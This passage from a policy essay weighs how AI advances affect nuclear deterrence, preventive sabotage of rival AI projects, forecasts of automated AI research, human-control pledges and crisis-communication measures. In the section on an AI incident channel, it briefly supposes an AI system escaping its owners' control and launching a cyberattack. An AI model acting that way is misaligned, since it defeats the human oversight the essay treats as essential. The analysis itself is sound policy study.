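The slow steps, such as building sensor factories and laying cable from ships, help the defender because they are hard to hide. The discovery itself may be almost invisible, though. Pruet and colleagues list research inside a data centre, where outsiders can observe little, among the things that could produce strategic surprise.

### Gradual gains and abrupt gains

A faster rival also raises the question of whether to stop it. Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. The leader can race on or agree to keep rough parity. The weaker country can wait, or it can attack the leader's AI programme. (The paper calls such an attack pre-emptive, but in the terms used here it is preventive.)

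In the gradual case, AI improves steadily as a country puts more resources into it. The weaker side falls further behind, but the loss stays bearable, and attacking would leave it worse off than waiting. In the abrupt case, capability jumps once a country passes some threshold, and the leader may gain a decisive advantage. Waiting could then leave the weaker side worse off than going to war.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference is. Let q be the chance that the leader gets ahead in a way that matters, L the weaker side's loss if that happens, s the chance that an attack prevents it, and C the weaker side's loss from attacking. An attack is worthwhile for the weaker side when s × q × L is greater than C. The numbers are illustrative, with C set at 30.

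| Situation | L | q | s | Loss an attack avoids | Weaker side's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | 10 | 90% | 50% | 4.5 | Wait |
| Abrupt gains | 100 | 90% | 50% | 45 | Attack |
| Abrupt, with an even chance of finding a response in time | 100 | 45% | 50% | 22.5 | Wait |
| Abrupt, leader's programme well protected | 100 | 90% | 20% | 18 | Wait |

In the gradual case, an attack at a cost of 30 does not make sense even if it is certain to work. The third row is a numerical example of the earlier point that a government able to respond in time has less reason to attack. The threat is as severe as in the second row, but waiting is now the better choice.

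However, the example assumes the losses of a war. If the attacker would lose only 2 by launching a cyberattack on the leader's computers, the attack would be worthwhile in the gradual case too. Low-level sabotage could therefore become common even if AI advances gradually, and it might provoke a war that neither side had a reason to start.

Pruet and colleagues describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere. Cybersecurity is their example, and the year's discoveries about encryption fit it. Smooth progress in AI can also have sudden military effects. Some manoeuvres look attractive for several moves and turn out badly only later, so a system that looks eight moves ahead can set a trap that a system looking seven ahead will miss. The extra move decides the result, although the investment behind it may have been small. A weaker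 government that watches only its rival's spending on computers might not anticipate this.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the abrupt case and try to make it less dangerous. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

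The threat is believable because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the biggest data centres give off too much heat to be buried easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that few suppliers can make the best chips. Under the proposal, governments would agree on a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, talk regularly about what would provoke it, and build up inspections so that each could see what the others were doing. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people.

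Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM would work by sabotaging the project before it succeeds. It therefore needs no retaliation, and the attacker doesn't have to be identifiable. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not reassuring, because five months after they wrote, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a country, because it loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals sabotage it. If success is worth 100 and sabotage is 90% likely, racing still returns 10 on average, so it beats stopping unless sabotage does the racer more than about 11 in further damage beyond the lost programme. In their essay, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow a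 determined racer, which would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That is reasonable, but it means the proposal would delay a rival more than deter it.

Other critics doubt that governments would know when to act. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years, and that vague limits can work, since nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. But the trigger they chose, the shift from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them, is unusually hard to observe. It depends on how a company works internally, and it may happen gradually over a year without a clear crossing point.

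Jason Ross Arnold and Rehman et al. worry about mistakes, such as an attack on a project that was nowhere near superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race and would exist without their proposal. They are partly right, but their proposal adds pressure, because a government that has publicly committed itself to sabotage has to act on uncertain intelligence or lose credibility.

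*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that MAIM discourages some kinds of protection. If developers secure their systems against cyberattack, rivals can threaten them only with missiles, and a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, and a stolen model spreads the danger that MAIM is meant to contain.

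Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the premise that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) would necessarily be able to dominate everyone else. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. If building it first brings a smaller advantage than it seems, L in the example falls, and the reason to attack weakens. But a government that believes the advantage is enormous still has that reason, whether or not it is right.

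RAND researchers have proposed the opposite remedy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry and the systems around it resilient enough to survive a rival's lead or attack, much as secure nuclear forces steadied the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. In the table, resilience affects both L and s, because a country that can absorb a shock loses less by waiting and a well-protected programme is a poor target. The leader's own resilience would not help a weaker country that remained exposed, so the leader would have to want its rival to be resilient too. Schelling's padlock argument also applies here, although few politicians would want to make it.

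### Forecasts that keep moving

Whether planners should worry about abrupt gains depends partly on how soon much more capable AI arrives. The most alarming current forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it couldn't have both. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

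Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked with the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Three months earlier, the chance of such a figure by November was below 4% under even METR's most aggressive model.

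Lifland and colleagues then extended the trend in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
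| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The six methods agree to within about a year and a half, but most draw on data from the same company, so an error in that data would affect those methods together. Davidson's model also assumes that AI can keep improving itself through software alone.

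The METR study has limits for outside readers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR called such answers very weak evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions partly by saying that the details would help others go faster.

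The group's record is another reason for care. *AI 2027* placed the full automation of programming by AI in 2027. In January 2026 the group moved that to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that little had changed.

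Good forecasters revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and the group also publishes its mistakes, which too few forecasters do. But a navy cannot redesign a submarine four times in a year. Fortunately, the difference between 2027 and 2034 matters much less for a submarine that retires in 2080 than it does for an AI company.

METR estimates that AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of research at Anthropic, where researchers work on software, use AI tools they build themselves and have few physical experiments to wait for. If that is right, a tenfold gain in undersea sensing by 2030 would require a much larger effect than the one measured today.

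### Organisations that set the pace

On the same day in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, predicted that AI would change the world more slowly. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they think the timing of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations adapt, which will be slower than the technology improves. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug will still need clinical trials that take years. They treat such delays as problems to study and reduce, for instance by asking which tests a computer could replace.

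They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR also saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

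Undersea sensing involves both kinds of task. A program can check whether it has picked a known submarine's signal out of recorded noise, but engineers must leave a sensor in the North Atlantic for two winters to learn whether it still works afterwards. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 could therefore be right even if the detection network takes until the 2050s.

The two groups disagree about whether sufficiently capable AI would also remove the slow steps. An AI better than any expert might design faster factories, or simulations good enough to replace most sea trials. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles "technological determinism" and don't share it. Armed forces offer mixed evidence for their argument. A government in a hurry can waive its own rules far more easily than a drug company can skip a trial. But it can't change the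 physical conditions at sea, and the record on replacing encryption and old targeting databases suggests that military organisations change slowly.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, shows that specialists also disagree about the danger. Its contributors consider whether the worst risks lie in the period before AGI, when nobody knows who is close to building it, or in the race itself.

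### Choosing a plan without choosing a forecast

A planner can compare plans by how badly each turns out in each possible future. In this invented example, each score shows how much worse off a country would be with that plan than with the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Submarines stay hidden | A detection network works by 2055 |
|---|---|---|
| Build every submarine as designed | 0 | 100 |
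| Abandon submarines for other forces now | 60 | 10 |
| Build in batches, with reviews and some other forces | 15 | 35 |

If p is the chance of a working network, the average loss is 15 + 20p for the mixed plan and 100p and 60 − 50p for the other two. The mixed plan has the lowest average loss when p is between about 19% and 64%. Two people who put p at 25% and 60% should therefore choose the same plan, even though they disagree sharply about the future. The range depends on the scores, and higher losses for the mixed plan would narrow it.

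RAND researchers Chorev and Predd go further in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), advising leaders to plan for severe cases whatever their own forecasts. They note that officials could see many of the forces behind the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had to improvise because they had not planned for the most severe forms those events might take. In the example, the mixed plan also has the smallest worst-case loss, 35. Being ready to change course if submarines become visible costs far less than spending as though they already had, though the paper's title could be misread as recommending the latter.

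Review points let planners revise a long-term plan. A navy that orders twelve boats in four batches can reconsider before each batch. But a shipyard that cannot count on the next order may lose skilled workers or charge more. Designers can also leave spare space and electrical power in a hull for equipment that nobody has invented yet.

A mix of forces is harder to defeat if each type has different weaknesses. Suppose submarines and mobile land missiles each have a 20% chance of becoming easy to find. If those risks are independent, the chance that both become easy to find is 4%. If one advance in AI would expose both, that chance could be as high as 20%. A planner worried about AI should therefore focus more on whether one discovery could defeat all the country's types of weapon than on how many types it has.

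A review depends on the evidence it considers, so a navy could agree in advance to watch for superconductors that work at practical temperatures, a sensor that finds one of its own submarines in a trial, or a rival placing large orders for sensors or cable. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking two measures of computing power: how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long it would need to redirect its computers to a national purpose in an emergency.

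Each indicator needs to be paired with an action that fits the time left. A navy might need 12 years to move its deterrent onto other weapons. In the earlier table, if only research speeds up, the network appears 20 years after the usable sensor, so the navy can wait for the sensor and have eight years to spare. If the later steps also run twice as fast, the gap shrinks to ten years, and a navy that waited for the sensor would be two years late. It would have to act on a promising laboratory result instead, which is much more likely to be a false alarm.

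### Preparing for a breakthrough that never comes

Precautions can cost more than the danger justifies. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening and would do $100 billion of damage, the average loss is $10 billion. Spending $1 billion a year for 20 years to prevent that damage would waste money even if the precautions worked perfectly. Spending for five years, and continuing for the other 15 only if a warning sign has appeared, would cost $6.5 billion on average if the sign appeared only when the breakthrough was coming. The saving disappears if the sign comes late or if officials cannot end the programme once it has staff, contractors and a senator's support.

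Spending on a forecast that proves wrong also leaves less money for what is needed. Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could invest too much in one path for AI and fall behind rivals that chose better or invested in something other than AI. An armed force that cut its maintenance budget to prepare for submarines becoming easy to detect might find that they are still hard to detect but can't leave port for lack of repairs.

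Resilience is the precaution least likely to be wasted, because planners do not have to guess which breakthrough will come. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares AI competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate benefits and subtract losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. It argues that in plausible middle scenarios, a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that was not the first to develop advanced AI pull ahead later. In milder futures the gain is smaller, but spare communication links and tested backup plans would still be useful in a storm, a cyberattack or an ordinary war.

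## Government measures that protect time to decide

Governments try to protect time for judgement by promising to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, changing their forces and launch procedures, talking to rivals, and setting rules for military software. To compare these measures, it helps to ask which step of the decision window each one lengthens, whom it binds, whether other countries can verify it, and what evidence suggests that it works. Diplomats have worked hardest on promises of human control, although these promises do not lengthen any step.

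### Seven promises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements and includes none from Israel or North Korea.

| Country | Date | What people will control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June and August 2022 | The weapons "at all times", and all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use |
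| France | August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | October 2022, repeated in May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| China | November 2024, with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | After a UN resolution of December 2024 | Decisions on nuclear use, a principle it urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse |
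| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

The American, British and French wording covers more than the final choice, because "informing" a decision includes telling the president what the sensors have detected. If software alone judged a warning to be real and wrote the only option given to the president, a launch the president approved would satisfy the sentence that China accepted but arguably break the American promise.

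Chris McGuire, a former US official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he suggested such a promise at the White House in 2021. Pentagon staff found it strange that anyone would need to say this. McGuire thinks the promise got into the 2022 nuclear review almost because the staff had more pressing concerns. It was easy to adopt because it ruled out something few people in Washington wanted to do. It could still matter later if a government under pressure reconsiders an automatic "dead hand".

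On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and each government included this in its own summary of their meeting. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, only a sign of shared intent. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported doubts about whether further talks would follow.

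Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what "major" or "involved" means.

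To verify any of these promises, a rival would have to inspect software and procedures that governments guard closely. Governments also disagree about wording. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define it, while Pakistan uses the phrase in its statement. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the United States promises human "control" over nuclear decisions but prefers human "judgement" for conventional weapons. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

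### A resolution without nuclear supporters

The UN General Assembly addressed the shortage of time directly in December 2025. The preamble to resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), warns that AI in nuclear command could bring "shortened action and response windows", above all at the decision to launch. In the resolution, the Assembly:

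- demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI;
- urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start a launch decision on their own;
- invites those states to tell others, voluntarily, how they carry the policies out.

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and is not legally binding. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the seven states in the table voted for the resolution, which called for human control, though India and Russia had not yet made the promises listed there.

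A commentary from RSIS sets out their reasons. The United States, Britain and France said that the text ignored the benefits of AI, and China gave a similar reason. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss it among themselves first. Pakistan thought the text covered too few risks and overlooked differences in how countries run their command systems. The objection about benefits is partly fair, since better warning software could give leaders more time to decide, but the resolution does not ban AI from nuclear command. The votes fit better with RSIS's own explanation, which is that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct.

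The United States also opposed a wider resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar text a year earlier. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) quotes the American complaint that the measure might lead to "a global governance regime" for a critical technology.

The February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain, achieved less than its 2024 predecessor. ThePrint reported that 35 of the 85 states attending signed its 20 principles that week. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Britain, France and Pakistan but not the United States or China. More than 60 states had endorsed the 2024 document, which called human control over nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The new document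 leaves out nuclear weapons, although an expert commission had recommended a binding agreement on them, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their conference. Countries without nuclear weapons can keep the subject on the agenda, but they cannot bind nuclear-armed states.

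### A person with no time

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human-control principle necessary but insufficient. A person with one minute and one source of information can do little but approve the machine's finding, as the Patriot crew did in 2003. A president can also be formally in control while choosing from a list that software wrote.

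The reply is that requiring a human decision, even a hurried one, rules out full automation and therefore a launch that nobody could stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 false alarms reach the launch decision. An automatic system that treats every alarm as real launches 100 times. A hurried officer who rejects one in five launches 80 times. An officer with time for an independent check that catches 99% of false alarms launches once. The promise to keep a person in the decision makes both officers' judgments possible, but in this example most of the reduction in launches comes from the extra time.

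Kimball wants to build the promise into the technical systems through "firebreaks", which block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. Warning software would have no physical connection to the launch system, and planners would not use AI to select nuclear targets before or during a war. Physical separation is more practical than the limit on targeting, because it works even when the officer on duty is tired or too trusting, and a government's own inspectors could check the wiring. It would not stop faulty warning software from misleading the people who operate the launch system.

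### Removing the deadline

A president prepared to lose the silo missiles could decide over hours or days rather than by minute 17 of Blair's schedule. Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Since 1998, India has backed a UN resolution on taking weapons off high alert, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

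The military objection is that a large attack could destroy most of the silo force on the ground. An enemy that expected the missiles to stay in their silos might find a first strike more attractive. This is a serious worry for a country that depends on silos, but much less so for one with submarines at sea.

Rivals also cannot verify a president's promise to wait, because the missiles can still launch within minutes. They could more easily check that warheads had been removed and stored elsewhere, but in a crisis each side would want to put its warheads back first, and the other could mistake this for preparation to attack. It would be safer to leave the missiles as they are and practise waiting. American administrations already say they do not rely on launch on warning, so they could run exercises in which the president lets minute 17 pass and the staff then plan a response with the surviving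 forces.

A government can tolerate this wait if its forces can survive an attack. But new submarines or mobile missiles take decades to field and compete with other weapons for money. Putting more warheads on a few submarines also means that more would be lost if an enemy learned to find them. Rivals can photograph and count submarines in port, but they cannot verify that the boats are safe at sea without destroying the secrecy that protects them.

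### Slowing the choices that can wait

Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, suggests that procedures could require the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before using nuclear weapons when time is not critical. The rule would apply when a president has hours or days to decide, which Chambers and colleagues thought more likely than having only minutes. Post sees "little benefit" in sole presidential authority in those cases. He co-authored the study by Slovic and colleagues on nuclear options, and was giving a personal view in *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative blog.

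Military planners could object that a required meeting might lead to leaks of the plan, or make enemies and allies doubt a nuclear threat. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as urgent, and a president who wanted to avoid the meeting could declare an emergency. The rule could base the exemption for emergencies on something officers can observe, such as two kinds of sensor detecting missiles in flight. If the president had two days to decide, a six-hour consultation would use an eighth of that time, and the president would still make the decision.

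The evidence for consulting advisers is mixed, since they can correct factual errors but may also strengthen a president's hawkish instincts. Congress could pass a public law requiring consultation, but outsiders might never learn whether a president had obeyed it.

Listing an option not to launch is the easiest change, and the option-menu experiments suggest that it makes restraint more likely. Researchers have tested such lists on the public but not on heads of government with a deadline. Officers may object that presidents already know they can refuse, and that the military should not nudge them towards doing nothing. Describing the option as neutrally as the strikes would largely answer these objections. The briefer could say which forces would survive, when the next sensor data would arrive and how long the president would still be able to retaliate. At minute 10 of Blair's schedule,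 the briefer would tell the president that radar data should arrive within five minutes and that submarines could fire after the attack, which would take a few seconds of a one-minute briefing.

### Asking the other side

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders can use a hotline to check whether a launch was an accident or a test, but an attacker would also say it was an accident.

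In the severe crisis from the Bayes example, a negative second check left a 34% chance of attack. If a government that had made a mistake would call to explain in 95% of cases, and an attacker would make the same call in 80%, the call lowers the chance only to about 30%. If the caller gives details that officers can check against their own radar, such as the launch site and planned course, and an attacker could fake this convincingly only 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 3%. The people who run a hotline therefore need quick access to technical data as well as a translator.

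Advance notices serve the same purpose before an alarm starts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, provided for 18 inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and notices of missile launches (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). The notices also reduced uncertainty about routine military movements (*After New START*, 2026). If officers know that a missile test is planned for Tuesday, they have less reason to see a launch that day as an attack.

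New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of the information sharing under it had already stopped. Russia suspended its part in inspections in 2023 and ended treaty notifications during the war in Ukraine. Expiry removed the legal limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, and the framework for restarting inspections. A separate 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches did not depend on New START.

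Russia had offered to observe New START's limits for another year. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. Moscow said afterwards that it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the offer included no verification and that budget cuts have left fewer American officials able to carry out a new agreement. Without inspections, each country may suspect the other of cheating even if both stay within the limits, so planners on both sides will tend to prepare for the worst.

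Talks since then have produced few details. China refused to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", pointing to the much larger American and Russian arsenals. When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi proposed a three-way crisis-communication mechanism, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Their declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

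### When a machine causes the incident

The most specific new measure is a channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. The two governments agreed to set it up in September 2026, along with a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred "super intelligence", but does not define an incident. An incident might be a cyberattack by an AI system that has escaped its owners' control, or a drone that opens fire.

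A communication channel between governments could be especially useful after a drone attack, when officials may not know whether anyone ordered it. The country that owns the drone would need to say quickly which system had fired, whether a person had approved the attack, and whether the system was now under control. Recalling its other drones in the area would make the explanation more believable, since the other side could watch them leave.

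Governments could also agree on rules to prevent such incidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other, and Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a similar one for autonomous systems. It could require uncrewed ships to signal that they are uncrewed and to keep a minimum distance from other vessels. Rivals could verify much of this at sea, because violations would affect them directly. Broader UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan for more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition had weakened the text.

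### Rules for software that advises

Garcia points out in *AI in military decision-making* that there is no generally accepted way to assess the risks of military AI. Users often cannot tell how a decision-support system reached its answer. The A Coruña principles call for robust testing and staff training but do not specify a standard. Four rules would address weaknesses seen in the false alarms, the simulations and the Iran campaign.

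Armed forces should test software and staff together under realistic deadlines, because GPT-5.2 seemed cautious until its games had a deadline. The scenarios should include outdated records, missing data and false warnings. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, 300 runs without a serious error would give 95% confidence that the true rate of such errors was below 1%. At seven minutes each, those runs would take 35 hours of playing time. Good results would show only how people behave when they know they are in an exercise.

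The software should also show how uncertain its output is. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. The display should be brief, because commanders in a hurry may want a clear answer, and a long list of caveats would use up the time it was supposed to protect. A short line could show how old the data are, which sensor has not reported, and how many of the last 50 similar alerts were false. This information is more useful than a precise-looking probability of attack, which would depend on a guess about the enemy's intentions.

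A warning should have a second source that does not pass through the same software. Keeping separate feeds costs money. Waiting for a radar to confirm a warning may take several minutes, so this rule conflicts most directly with the demand for speed. It also has the strongest evidence, because direct sensor data showed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were false.

Finally, the system should record what it displayed, what the user opened, how long the user looked at it and what the user decided. These records don't give anyone more time during a crisis, but they can show beforehand that human control has become a formality. If a proper check of a target takes five minutes and the records show that half the approvals took less than eight seconds, a commander could add reviewers or shorten the target list before anyone made a fatal mistake. Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports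 to other countries. Auditors with security clearance could examine the full records, but rivals would probably see only a summary, because the details would reveal how the military chooses targets.

### Slowing down alone

After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to act faster than their opponents. A government that adds checks while its rival removes them may fear losing the first hours of a war. That fear is justified in some kinds of fighting, such as missile defense at sea, where a ship may sink if it waits two minutes for approval to shoot down a missile.

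Fast automation is much less justified for nuclear retaliation. A country whose submarines can still fire tomorrow gains little by deciding in six minutes instead of six hours. Speed would help a country trying to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles before they could launch, but that plan is also the most likely to make the enemy launch early. Governments can therefore use fast automation to defend ships without making nuclear decisions at the same pace.

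The table applies the four questions to each measure and adds whether a country would benefit from adopting it alone.

| Measure | Step it lengthens | Whom it binds | Can a rival verify it? | Evidence that it works | Worth adopting alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control | None, but it keeps a person in the choice | The state that makes it | Hardly | Reasoning, with no direct test | Yes |
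| Ending reliance on launch on warning | Choice | The state's leaders and forces | Only if it disables missiles | Theory and estimated timings | Yes, if other forces can survive |
| Forces that can survive an attack | Choice | The state's own budget | Numbers, but not locations | Theory and Cold War experience | Yes |
| Required consultation | Consultation | The president | The law, but not obedience to it | Mixed studies of groups | Yes |
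| Explicit option not to launch | None, but it makes waiting easier to choose | The staff who brief the president | No | Surveys of the public | Yes |
| Hotlines and incident channels | Verification | Both sides | Yes, by using them | Plausible, but hard to measure | No, they need two sides |
| Launch notices | Verification | The state that sends them | Yes, by tracking the launch | The lost Norwegian notice of 1995 | Yes |
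| Weapons limits with inspections | None directly, but they make planning less uncertain | All parties | Yes | Years of compliance with New START | Rarely |
| Rules for decision-support software | Verification and choice | The state's forces and suppliers | Hardly | False alarms and tests of AI models | Yes |

Most of the measures worth adopting unilaterally protect a government from its own mistakes, so they still help if a rival refuses to copy them. For the same reason, it matters less if they are secret. For example, a rule requiring an independent radar report benefits an American president whether or not Beijing can confirm that the rule exists.

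A country with vulnerable forces should make those forces and its command posts safer before it gives up launch on warning, because giving it up first could tempt an enemy to strike. It may not be able to afford this without help or restraint from a stronger rival. The rival could begin by giving notice of its own missile tests, even if it receives none in return, because it is safer itself when the officers watching its launches know they are tests.
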